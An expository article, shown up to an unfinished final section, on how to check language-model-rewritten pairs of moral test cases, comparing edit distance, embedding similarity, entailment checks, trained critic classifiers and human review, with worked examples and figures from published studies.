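# Checking Moral Test Cases Rewritten by Language Models: Automated Filters, Human Review and Remaining Error

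## What a valid pair of moral cases requires

Researchers who study how language models handle moral questions usually give a model short written scenarios and record its verdict on each, for instance whether somebody acted wrongly. Many present the scenarios in pairs that tell almost the same story but differ in one feature, such as whether the agent meant to cause harm, and check whether the verdict changes.

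The use of paired cases comes from moral psychology. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five railway workers. In one version, a bystander can save them by pulling a switch that diverts the trolley towards a single worker. In the other, the bystander has to push a large stranger into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but people accept pulling the switch far more readily than pushing the stranger. Researchers now give language models the same kind of test, with many of the cases written by other language models. A model that rewrites a case to change one feature can easily change something else, so the pairs need checking before anyone draws conclusions from them.

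### Why pairs, and why models write them

A model can reach a sensible verdict for a bad reason, or because its training text contained the same case and its answer. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers from Google DeepMind and others. The paper distinguishes moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter). For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. One verdict on one case cannot show whether a model responds to the relevant details and ignores the irrelevant ones.

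Pairs also remove the need for an answer key of correct verdicts. Existing evaluations mostly measure whether a model matches human judgments on curated scenarios, according to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*. But human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and online survey panels increasingly return answers written by chatbots, as Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They object even more strongly to using a second language model as the grader, because it would need the very ability under test, and they compare this to "having the students mark each other's homework". With a pair, the researcher doesn't have to know the right verdict on either case, only whether the difference between the cases should matter, which is a much smaller assumption. But the test does depend on the two cases differing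 in the way the researcher thinks they do.

Psychologists' hand-written vignettes isolate one factor at a time, but there are few of them. Stories scraped from the internet are plentiful but uneven. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to get both control and scale by having GPT-4 fill in the blanks of a fixed template, which produced 400 test items from 50 scenarios. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write eleven kinds of variant for 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, a volume of writing that few research groups could pay people to produce.

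### Change pairs and invariance pairs

A pair consists of a base case, which is the original scenario, and a rewrite, which is the model's version of it. The rewrite should change only one thing, called the target feature. There are two kinds of pairs, depending on whether the target feature matters morally.

In a change pair, the target feature is morally relevant, so the verdict may or should differ. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, start from a story in which a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. In one rewrite, the hostages become "your family". In an invariance pair, the target feature is morally irrelevant, so the verdict should stay the same. For example, one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites adds a detail about unusually warm weather for the season to an account of a relationship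 quarrel.

The usual summary figure is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the tested model's verdict differs between the two cases. A low flip rate on invariance pairs is encouraging but weak evidence by itself. As Kilov and colleagues point out, a model that returned the same boilerplate for every scenario would pass all of them, but it would fail the change pairs. Some flips are noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore put each unaltered dilemma to each model three times before counting anything as an effect of the rewrite.

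A faulty rewrite causes different errors in the two kinds of pair. If a supposedly irrelevant edit introduces a relevant difference, a model that rightly changes its verdict looks unstable. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports this kind of false alarm in consistency tests on general language tasks, not moral ones, where a paraphrase or misspelling sometimes changed the meaning. In a change pair, an unintended difference can cause a flip that testers wrongly attribute to the target feature, or cancel a flip that the feature would have caused.

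### Dana's ladder

An invented example makes this easier to see. The target feature is consent.

| Case | Text |
|---|---|
| Base case | Dana borrows a neighbour's ladder without asking and returns it that evening. |
| Rewrite A | Dana borrows a neighbour's ladder after asking and returns it that evening. |
| Rewrite B | Dana borrows an elderly neighbour's ladder after asking, on a day when the neighbour needs it, and returns it that evening. |

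Rewrite A adds only that Dana asked first, and the reader has to assume that the neighbour said yes. Rewrite B also says that Dana asked first, but it adds that the neighbour is elderly and needs the ladder that day.

Suppose a model judges the base case acceptable because the ladder came back by evening, and Rewrite B wrong because an old neighbour had to do without it. A researcher who believes that only consent changed will conclude that the model treats borrowing as worse when permission is asked. Now suppose a second model judges the base case wrong because Dana did not ask, and Rewrite B wrong because of the neighbour's need. Its verdict does not flip, so the researcher concludes that it ignores consent, even though its verdict might well have flipped on Rewrite A. Neither conclusion is justified, because both models' verdicts on Rewrite B depended on the neighbour's need.

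A pair is valid when the target feature changed, no off-target change occurred and both texts are coherent. An off-target change is any other change that could affect the moral verdict. The base case forms a valid pair with Rewrite A but not with Rewrite B, which changes consent and reads well but also contains an off-target change.

Real sets of cases fall short on each of these conditions. Sometimes the target feature never changes. Fränken and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell a harm that serves as a means to the agent's goal from one that is only a side effect, so they had to split the generation into two steps and supervise the first. Cases can also be incoherent. The emotional version of the hostage story has the victims' screams "breaking through the recording", although the story has not mentioned a recording before then.

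Off-target changes also occurred in moral cases written before language models. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) reviewed dilemmas that psychologists had been using for over a decade. In one, the reader inspects a nuclear plant, suspects that it breaks safety rules, and must then decide whether to push the plant's foreman into an overheating fuel assembly to save a city. The foreman looks partly responsible for the accident, while the people who could be sacrificed in the other dilemmas were all bystanders. This matters because people sacrifice a culprit more easily than a random bystander. Christensen and colleagues removed the suspicion about safety and corrected the backgrounds of characters in three other dilemmas.

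None of this depends much on how many words change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a deliberate one-letter edit that turns a person who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" into one who did it "to shave him".

### Features that will not change alone

Consent to a loan is one of the easiest moral features to change on its own, but even changing that changes something else. Once Dana has asked, the neighbour knows where the ladder is and can plan around its absence. Intention is much harder to isolate. Making an accidental injury deliberate also makes it seem more likely, because people who are trying to hurt somebody tend to succeed. A writer can state the same probability in both versions, which makes the story sound less natural, but readers may still see a difference. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports an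 experiment with judges, attorneys and a control group in which the accidental and intentional stories covered an equivalent range of harms. Participants still rated the intentional harms as more severe, and the effect was large.

Changing other features can add characters to the story. In one of Fränken and colleagues' stories, Noor is an architect who can renovate a park but would have to close it for a while. In the version about acting, Noor renovates the park. In the version about failing to act, someone else has to renovate it, so the story includes a colleague whose project Noor does not prevent. That colleague now shares the blame. To make the harm inevitable, the story adds a city mandate that would have closed the park anyway, which arguably also makes the renovation look officially approved. Christensen and colleagues noticed a similar problem in an earlier set of human-written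 dilemmas. Whenever the agent did the harm directly, the harm was also a means to the agent's goal, so nobody could tell which of the two had affected people's judgments.

Invariance pairs have the same problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that retelling a dilemma from another point of view can subtly change who seems to be in control or how noticeable the intentions are.

Many pairs could never literally meet the standard that "only the intended feature changed." A reviewer can instead apply a weaker standard and check that nothing on a stated list changed, though published lists differ a good deal.

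| Study | What varies | What should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | Direct or indirect involvement, who benefits, whether the death was avoidable, whether the harm is intended | Length and style, where the words "kill" and "save" appear, characters' prior guilt, type of wrong (always killing) |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Stated benefits, emotional detail, closeness to the victims | Available actions, number of agents, core outcomes |
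| van Nuenen and Sachdeva, trivial-detail rewrites | One irrelevant detail, such as the weather | Relationships, intentions, outcomes, anything else that could affect moral judgment |

The last entry in the table is of limited help. A model can leave alone anything that could affect moral judgment only if it can already identify what does, and that ability is roughly what the finished test is meant to measure. "Core outcomes" is also open to interpretation. One rewrite of the hostage story adds that killing the leader could prevent "further crimes by the gang", while the base case mentions only the hostages. This could count as a new outcome or as a more explicit statement of the old one.

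A workable list for Dana's case would include the ladder's return that evening, the neighbour's age, the neighbour's need for the ladder and Dana's reason for borrowing it. Rewrite B changes two of these facts, and a reviewer can see that without having a view on the ethics of borrowing.

### From generation to release

In the first step of a typical pipeline, the writing model receives the base case, an instruction that names the target feature and, ideally, a list of what must stay fixed, and it returns a rewrite. At this stage, researchers also drop base cases that cannot take the change, such as a story with only one person when the change is to bring the victim closer to the agent.

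A rule-based filter then applies tests that don't require understanding the text, such as length limits, banned words or scores from a word list. It can reject a rewrite that is identical to its base case or three times as long. Kilov and colleagues, for example, accepted added "irrelevant" detail only when the new text scored as less morally loaded than the old one, based on a dictionary of moral vocabulary.

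Rewrites that pass the earlier checks go to a classifier or a judge model. The classifiers used here, called critics, are trained on human quality ratings to accept or reject generated text. A judge model is a general language model prompted to assess the pair. Either can in principle reject a rewrite because of its meaning, so this is the first stage that could reject the elderly neighbour example.

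Human review usually comes last because it costs the most. In an audit, reviewers read a sample of the surviving pairs and answer a fixed list of questions about each. They can reject the pairs they read, but can only estimate how many of the rest are bad. If the result is poor, the researchers can send the whole batch back. After the audit, they release the set, including the unread pairs. Many projects skip stages. Sauter and Schirmer, for example, went straight from GPT-4o to manual review.

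Each stage checks only the pairs that passed the previous one. If an early filter rejects a valid pair by mistake, human reviewers never see it, and no one can tell how often this happens without sampling the rejected pairs.

### Measuring a check

The discard rate is the share of generated pairs that a check removes. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had five annotators rate 242 pairs of short phrases. The researchers kept 227 pairs under a rule they had set before rating began, so the discard rate was about 6%. Papers often report this number, but it is not very informative because it counts both bad pairs removed correctly and good pairs removed by mistake.

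Two other quantities pull those apart. A filter's sensitivity is the share of invalid pairs that it catches, and its specificity is the share of valid pairs that it keeps. What a user of the finished test cares about is the remaining error, the share of invalid pairs among those that passed every check. For a single filter, if *q* is the share of invalid pairs before filtering,

remaining error = *q*(1 − sensitivity) / [*q*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *q*) × specificity]

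In a hypothetical example, a filter with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% checks 1,000 pairs, 200 of them invalid. It catches 160 invalid pairs and wrongly discards 80 valid ones, a discard rate of 24%. Of the 760 pairs left, 40 are invalid, so the remaining error is about 5%. Discarding 24% of the pairs at random would leave the error at 20%. The results also depend on how many invalid pairs the writing model produces. If only 50 of the 1,000 pairs had been invalid, the same filter would have reduced the error to about 1%, but 95 of its 135 discards would have been valid pairs.

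These sums assume that somebody knows which pairs are invalid. In practice the knowledge comes from human reviewers, and they disagree. Researchers commonly report their agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. When nearly every pair is good, kappa can be low even though the reviewers usually agree. Suppose two reviewers each pass 95 pairs out of 100 and agree on 92. If they had each chosen their 95 at random, they would have agreed on about 90, so *p*ₑ is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. The reviewers may still be careful, but the sample has so few bad pairs that they had little opportunity to show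 it.

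## Comparing the two texts: edit distance, similarity and entailment

The checks that take the least effort run a fixed calculation on a base case and its rewrite, without anyone reading either text. Some calculations count the words that differ, some score how close the texts are in meaning, and some test whether a given statement follows from each text. These calculations, and most of the evidence about how well they work, come from general language research.

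### Counting edits

Word-level edit distance is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Rewrite A of the ladder story swaps "without" for "after", so its distance from the base case is 1. Rewrite B has a distance of 11 because it makes the same swap, changes "a" to "an", and inserts "elderly" and the eight-word clause about the neighbour needing the ladder.

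Long texts have room for more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide by length. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), which has models edit texts to explain their own decisions, divides by the length of the longer text:

normalised edit distance = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / length of the longer text

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) subtracts a normalised distance from 1, so that identical texts score 1 instead of 0.

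Rewrite A scores 1/12, or 0.08, and Rewrite B scores 11/21, or 0.52. A researcher who rejected everything above 0.3 would keep A, the good rewrite, and reject B, the bad one, but only because the story is a single sentence. Sauter and Schirmer's base cases average about 36 words. The table shows what happens if Dana's story is lengthened to 36 words by adding the same 24 words to every version. The last three rows are Sauter and Schirmer's rewrites of the hostage story.

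| Rewrite | Edits | Words in longer text | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite A, one-sentence story | 1 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Rewrite B, one-sentence story | 11 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Rewrite A, 36-word story | 1 | 36 | 0.03 |
| Rewrite B, 36-word story | 11 | 45 | 0.24 |
| Hostages become "your family" | 4 | 33 | 0.12 |
| Benefits of the killing spelled out | 11 | 44 | 0.25 |
| Victims' screams added | 12 | 45 | 0.27 |

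Any limit loose enough to accept all three hostage rewrites also accepts both versions of Dana's longer story. In a still longer text, Rewrite B would pass even a strict limit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set edit limits of 10 percent for their Reddit dilemmas, and eleven edits are within that limit for any story of at least 110 words.

Tightening the limit doesn't solve the problem, because an off-target change can be very short. If Rewrite A also changed "evening" to "winter", it would contain only one more edit, but Dana would keep the ladder for months.

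The right limit also depends on the target feature. Sauter and Schirmer's relational rewrites average 38 words, barely more than the base cases, while the emotional ones average 49. These averages cover somewhat different sets of stories, since not every change was possible in every story. A single limit for the whole set would either reject most of the emotional rewrites or do nothing to restrict the relational ones.

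*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses a more sensible measure, though for tabular data rather than stories. Its "excess distance" is the distance beyond the smallest sufficient edit. Changing consent in the ladder story takes one edit, so Rewrite B has an excess of ten. A computer can search for the smallest sufficient edit to tabular data, but somebody has to write the one for a story, and a researcher who did that for every pair would no longer need the writing model.

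### Thirty small rewordings

Edit distance also counts every substitution equally, regardless of its effect on meaning. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people and language models writing together, gives the example of a temperature that changes from "273 K" to "298 K". Only two characters differ, as might happen with a harmless typo, but the edit changes a fact.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* provides the best evidence that this matters for moral text. The paper tests whether models can stand in for human participants. An earlier team had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. The researchers took 30 of those scenarios, put them into the same "Person X" format, and wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning.

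They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the original items or the reworded ones, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The instructions warned that some behaviours would seem bizarre and that these were not errors. Four models received the same instructions plus some example ratings, and answered ten times each: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments. (The paper often writes "GPT-4" where it means GPT-4o-mini.)

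| Change in wording | Word edits | Human mean, before and after | GPT-4o-mini mean, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to "shame" him / "shave" him | 1 | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" / "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 1 | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its "owner" / "key" | 1 | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
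| Set traps to kill "stray cats" / "rats" | 2 | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
| Drove "an hour" / "a second" out of their way for a friend | 2 | 3.14 / 3.01 | 3.78 / 3.76 |

The beard item has a normalised distance of 1/13, slightly less than that of Rewrite A in its one-sentence form, but people's average rating changed by more than three points. The item about a detour for a friend had two edits, and its average rating changed by about a tenth of a point. No limit on edit size could separate these two items correctly, because the detour item was edited more even though its rating changed far less.

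Across all 30 items, the human averages shifted by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR. The correlation between human and model ratings was 0.97 or higher for every model on the original wording, but fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the new wording.

The researchers chose these edits because they changed the meaning, so the study shows that a tiny edit can make a large moral difference, but not how often a writing model makes such an edit by accident. People also disagreed more about most of the reworded items. The 0.48 for "shave" is an average of widely varying answers, and some participants may have missed the changed letter. The four models are old, and their scores may be a poor guide to how current models would score, but the human ratings are enough to rule out edit distance as a measure of moral change.

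### Similarity scores and duplicates

An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, which works like a direction in space. Texts with related meanings get similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 when the directions are identical and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Unlike edit distance, it can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.

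Sauter and Schirmer ran this check on moral dilemmas, some of which they had edited to be more neutral before generating any rewrites. The average similarity between an edited dilemma and its original was 0.90, compared with 0.27 between edited dilemmas and randomly chosen originals. They conclude that the edits preserved the meaning of the dilemmas.

That is true in a loose sense. The comparison with random pairs shows only that an edited hostage story is still recognisably a hostage story. The researchers report that the cases that differed most from their originals were ones where they deliberately changed the relationship between the characters. Closeness to the victim is one of their target features, so an average of 0.90 is compatible with changes that matter.

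Similarity scores can miss a change in meaning partly because words with opposite meanings appear in similar sentences. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* notes that most language models have treated "good" and "bad" as very similar, though larger models do so less often. A similarity score also reduces the whole story to one number, so changing one fact in a long text has little effect on it.

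Researchers also use similarity to remove near-duplicates from a collection of base cases, where a high score is a reason to reject a case. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 1,142 easy moral scenarios and dropped one at random from each pair that scored above 0.6. They ran the filter first on the situations within each moral rule and then on the full scenarios across all rules. Their score was also a cosine, but they calculated it from simple word counts rather than embeddings.

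The two uses are easy to confuse in a pipeline. Measured on word counts, Dana's base case has a similarity of 11/12, or 0.92, to Rewrite A and 0.72 to Rewrite B. A duplicate filter with Scherrer and colleagues' threshold would remove at least one text from each pair, so it has to run on the base cases before anyone generates rewrites from them.

### Making the change and keeping the edit small

A small edit is useless if it doesn't change the target feature. Language models often edit too little to change it fully, and when researchers push them to do so, they tend to change more of the text.

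*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) measures this trade-off with a system called iFlip. A language model edits a text to try to change the label that a classifier gives it. If the label stays the same, the model receives feedback and tries again, stopping as soon as the label changes. The tasks are classifying film reviews (positive or negative), news articles (four topics) and pairs of sentences (whether one follows from the other), and none of them is moral. The paper counts an edit as "valid" when the label flips, and measures how small the edit is by the text's embedding similarity to the original.

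Compared with three earlier methods, iFlip raised the share of successful flips by an average of 78.8% in relative terms and lowered similarity by 4.95%, but the results varied widely between tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B as the writer, a simple request for a minimal edit flipped 92% of the film reviews at a similarity of 0.87. The version of iFlip that combined several kinds of feedback flipped all of them and kept similarity higher, at 0.90. On news topics, the simple request flipped only 42% of the articles, at a similarity of 0.71. iFlip flipped 98%, but similarity fell to 0.46.

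This is probably because a reviewer's opinion often appears in only a few phrases, while an article's topic appears throughout. Moral features probably also differ in how much of the text they involve. Changing whether Dana consents takes one word, while turning an act into a failure to act, as in Fränken and colleagues' park story, can require adding a person to the story.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models often made off-target changes, rephrasing whole sentences even when told which words mattered most. When the researchers removed the rule that stops at the first success, later rounds undid some of the successful flips and usually made more extensive edits. Anyone who asks a model to polish a working rewrite should therefore check it again.

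Their definition of validity doesn't work for moral testing, however. If researchers kept only rewrites that flipped the tested model's verdict, the flip rate would be 100% by construction. For a moral pair, researchers need to confirm that the story's target feature changed, regardless of the model's verdict.

### Entailment checks

An entailment check tests particular statements instead of the text as a whole. A trained model takes a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels. If the premise is true, "entailment" means that the hypothesis must be true, "contradiction" means that it must be false, and "neutral" means that it could be either.

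For a change pair, the check starts from the list of facts that should stay fixed. Somebody writes each fact as a short sentence, and the model tests whether the rewrite entails it. This is one-way entailment, and it shows whether the listed facts survived. The next step takes a sentence that states the target feature as it stood in the base case, here "Dana did not ask first". The base case should entail it and the rewrite should contradict it. These are the labels that a faultless entailment model would give for the ladder story:

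| Hypothesis | Base case | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana returned the ladder that evening | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Dana did not ask first | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The neighbour needed the ladder that day | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |

With only the first two hypotheses, Rewrite B passes because it contains everything it should, even though it changes consent. Adding a detail to a text doesn't stop it from entailing what it did before, so a one-way check can catch missing or changed facts but not added ones. Likewise, in the hostage story, the added "further crimes by the gang" would pass any check on whether the hostages still need saving.

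The third hypothesis does expose Rewrite B, because the label differs between the two versions. But the base case never mentions the neighbour's need, so a researcher has to think of it in advance, and nobody can list every fact that a story leaves out.

Two-way entailment is stricter because it requires each text to entail the other, which means that they say the same thing. This suits invariance pairs in which the rewrite is only supposed to rephrase the original. Any added detail makes the check fail, because the original doesn't entail it.

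A change pair should fail a two-way entailment check on the full texts, because the two versions differ in the target feature. One solution is to cut the target phrase from both texts and compare what is left. With "without asking" and "after asking" removed, the base case and Rewrite A are identical. Rewrite B still fails the check because it includes an elderly neighbour who needs the ladder, which the base case doesn't entail.

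Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, built a similar idea into a filter for product reviews. The goal is to reverse the opinion about one aspect of a product, such as a laptop's battery, and leave the opinion about its screen alone. Their system converts both texts into graphs of how the things in each sentence relate to each other, leaves out the part that expresses the target opinion, and calculates

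preservation = links in both graphs / links in either graph

They added the graphs because embedding similarity can miss changes in structure, such as a lost causal relation. The same filter uses a classifier to check that opinions about all other aspects are unchanged, sets limits on edit distance and similarity, and rejects contradictions such as a trackpad that is "poor and smooth". For moral cases, the equivalent would be a separate test for each item on the list of fixed facts. Cutting out the target works well when the target is confined to a phrase, but badly when it runs through the whole story.

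Invariance pairs that add an irrelevant detail are the hardest to check with entailment. A two-way check correctly rejects Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's sentence about the warm weather, because it adds new information. A one-way check accepts it, but would also accept a sentence about a neighbour in need. Both details are neutral relative to the base case, because the three labels describe only what follows from what, not whether a detail matters morally.

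### Agreement with human readers

No published study appears to have measured how well edit distance or entailment scores predict people's judgments of whether a moral pair is valid. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of material, and it offers little support for using edit size as a predictor.

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations, which describe how a classifier's prediction would change if some of its inputs changed. The explanations used tabular data on mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Participants judged whether each explanation was accurate, understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers compared these ratings with seven automatic scores, including the number of features changed and the total size of the change. The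 correlations were generally weak and varied a lot between the three datasets. Combining several scores didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings and often made them worse.

With 25 to 30 examples per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations (0.5 or more), so it doesn't rule out a modest link. It also measured whether people liked an explanation, which is quite different from whether only one thing changed in a story.

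Speech recognition offers a closer parallel to invariance pairs, because the question there is whether two texts mean the same thing. The standard score, word error rate, is a word-level edit distance divided by the length of the correct transcript. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (2026) compares such scores with human judgments. Where the human raters all agreed, word error rate scored 62.5% and an embedding-based measure scored 88.8%. Where 70% of the raters agreed, the scores were 53.6% and 78.8%. So embeddings match people's judgments of meaning much better than word-level edit distance does, at least for errors in transcripts.

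### Catching gross failures

The checks are much better at rejecting obvious failures, such as unchanged copies of the base case. A similarity near 0.27, the average Sauter and Schirmer reported for random pairs, suggests that the model has written a different story. A rewrite that contradicts a listed fact probably violates the instruction.

In *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024) ran two filters that need no model calls before using GPT-4o to check the labels. They worked with restaurant and business reviews, requests to a virtual assistant, and tweets. The first filter used simple text patterns to remove outputs that repeated the prompt, had the wrong format or broke off. The second checked that the new text still matched a pattern of words and grammar learned from the original, and between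 81% and 94% of the texts did, depending on the dataset. The model calls for all their experiments, including the training comparisons, cost about $400, and the price of GPT-4o had fallen by 79% by the time they published.

Edit distance is also repeatable, so another laboratory can recompute it from the released pairs and get the same number. Embedding and entailment scores are repeatable if the researchers name the exact model they used, as Sauter and Schirmer did for their similarity check.

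## Classifiers trained on human ratings

Entailment labels can't separate morally relevant details from irrelevant ones, because that requires some knowledge of what people find morally relevant. A classifier can learn this from several thousand human ratings and then rate any number of further examples at almost no cost.

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used a critic to build δ-Rules-of-Thumb, a dataset they describe in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* GPT-3 wrote the first part of the dataset, and a current model would make fewer mistakes, so the error rates are out of date. But few moral datasets come with as many figures on what each filter removed and how people judged the result.

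### Ways to set a fire

The researchers took everyday actions from an existing collection of social norms and looked for contexts that make each action more or less acceptable. For example, setting a fire is fine "at a BBQ" and worse "to get revenge". The action alone serves as the base case, and the action with a context added serves as the rewrite. They built the dataset in five steps.

1. GPT-3 wrote two contexts in each direction for 60,000 actions. This produced 212,000 contexts, each with a short rationale.
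2. Crowdworkers rated 20,000 GPT-3 contexts, three people to each, and the researchers trained a critic on the majority answers.
3. The critic scored GPT-3's contexts from 0 to 1. The researchers kept those above 0.8 and trained a much smaller "student" model, Flan-T5, to write similar ones.
4. The student wrote ten contexts in each direction for new actions. The critic removed the bad ones, an entailment filter removed repetitions, and the researchers retrained the student on the rest. They did this twice.
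5. The latest student wrote contexts for 94,000 more actions. The researchers pooled these with the earlier training sets, raised the critic's threshold to 0.96 and released the 578,000 contexts that passed, covering 115,000 actions. They also trained a final student on them.

Rao and colleagues call a context valid if it moves the action's acceptability in the requested direction. This condition is much weaker than the one for a valid pair. For the action of letting your mother borrow your car, the dataset includes one context in which she can't afford a car and needs to get to a job interview, and another in which she is driving under the influence of drink or drugs. Both contexts are valid, but they make a bad pair because they differ in her sobriety, her finances and her reason for driving. The crowdworkers' form had no question about off-target changes, so the critic could not learn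 to detect them.

### Removing repetitions

The entailment filter here has a different job from the entailment checks on a base case and its rewrite. It compares the contexts for one action with each other and removes those that say the same thing. It goes through the candidates *c*₁, *c*₂, … in order and applies this rule:

accept(*c*ᵢ) if, for every earlier *c*ⱼ: not accept(*c*ⱼ), or *P*(*c*ᵢ entails *c*ⱼ) < 0.5, or *P*(*c*ⱼ entails *c*ᵢ) < 0.5

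The filter drops a context only if it and a context already kept entail each other. Suppose the candidates for setting a fire are "at a barbecue", "during a barbecue" and "at a barbecue on a dry hillside". The filter keeps the first and drops the second, which means the same. It keeps the third because "at a barbecue on a dry hillside" entails "at a barbecue", but not the reverse.

The order can affect the result. If A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C, the filter keeps A and C when A comes first, but only B when B comes first.

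### What the filters discarded

The paper gives the size of the training set with and without each filter, so readers can estimate most of the discard rates.

| Step | Without the filter | With the filter | Discard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, GPT-3 contexts | 143,000 | 85,000 | 41% |
| Entailment filter, first retraining | 492,000 | 434,000 | 12% |
| Entailment filter, second retraining | 567,000 | 466,000 | 18% |

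GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts, but the training set without the critic has only 143,000, and the paper's text doesn't explain the missing 69,000. The entailment filter may have removed some of them, since the pseudocode in the appendix runs it on GPT-3's output too. But GPT-3 wrote only two contexts in each direction, so to remove all 69,000, the filter would have had to find a repetition in about 65% of these pairs. That seems too many, given how little it removed later from sets of up to ten. Another step probably removed some of the 69,000.

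The final threshold of 0.96 also discarded many contexts that had passed the critic at 0.8. The three earlier training sets contained 985,000 such contexts, and the last round of filtering removed at least 407,000 of them, or more if some of the released contexts came from outside those sets.

### Accuracy and cost of the critic

The crowdworkers read an action with its context and chose whether the context had the intended moral effect, no effect or the opposite effect. The researchers merged the last two answers into "invalid". They trained the critic on 80% of the data and split the rest into validation and test sets, keeping only contexts on which all three raters agreed.

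The critic's accuracy was 88% on the validation set and 86% on the test set, but both figures overstate how well it works. About three-quarters of the rated contexts were valid, so a critic that accepted everything would have scored about 75% on a similar mix. Both sets also contained only cases on which the raters were unanimous, which are easier to classify. When raters later assessed the models' output and the finished dataset, all three agreed on only 57% of the contexts. The researchers don't report the critic's accuracy on contexts that divided raters, where a moral filter is presumably most likely to go wrong.

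Rao and colleagues aimed to pay crowdworkers $15 an hour but don't report the total cost. They collected three ratings for each of 20,000 contexts, or 60,000 ratings. If each rating took 30 seconds, the work would take 500 hours and cost $7,500 before the platform's fees. Training the critic took about three hours on one graphics card.

### The critic's scores and people's ratings

The researchers had each model write its single most likely context for a set of new actions. The critic scored the contexts, and human raters could mark each one as invalid, or as shifting the action's acceptability "slightly" or "significantly". The paper reports the share of valid contexts and a second score in which a slight shift counts as half. The last column shows the approximate share of significant shifts, calculated from these two figures.

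| Model | Passed the critic at 0.8 | Mean critic score | Valid according to people | Significant shift according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53% | 0.69 | 56% | 18% |
| First student, trained without the critic | 60% | 0.68 | 51% | 27% |
| First student | 68% | 0.75 | 54% | 30% |
| Second student | 75% | 0.80 | 60% | 36% |
| Third student | 79% | 0.83 | 62% | 38% |
| Final student | 86% | 0.88 | 71% | 41% |

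The share that passed the critic rose by 33 percentage points from GPT-3 to the final student, while the share that people considered valid rose by only 15. The first student did better than GPT-3 according to the critic and slightly worse according to people.

People rated 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 contexts from the released dataset as valid, so the remaining error was about 14%, even by the paper's weaker definition. All 1,000 contexts had scored above 0.96. If the scores were true probabilities, fewer than 4% would have been invalid.

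The invalid contexts from the final student model fall into three groups. Some are trivial, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Some are far-fetched, such as joining a chess team whose members have all been convicted of a serious crime. Others have the opposite effect to the one requested. For example, the model generated a recipient's financial vulnerability as a reason why giving money is less acceptable.

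The paper also reports that the final student outperformed GPT-4, 86% to 77%. But this comparison uses only the critic's scores, and the student had learned from text that the same critic selected.

### How selection inflates a score

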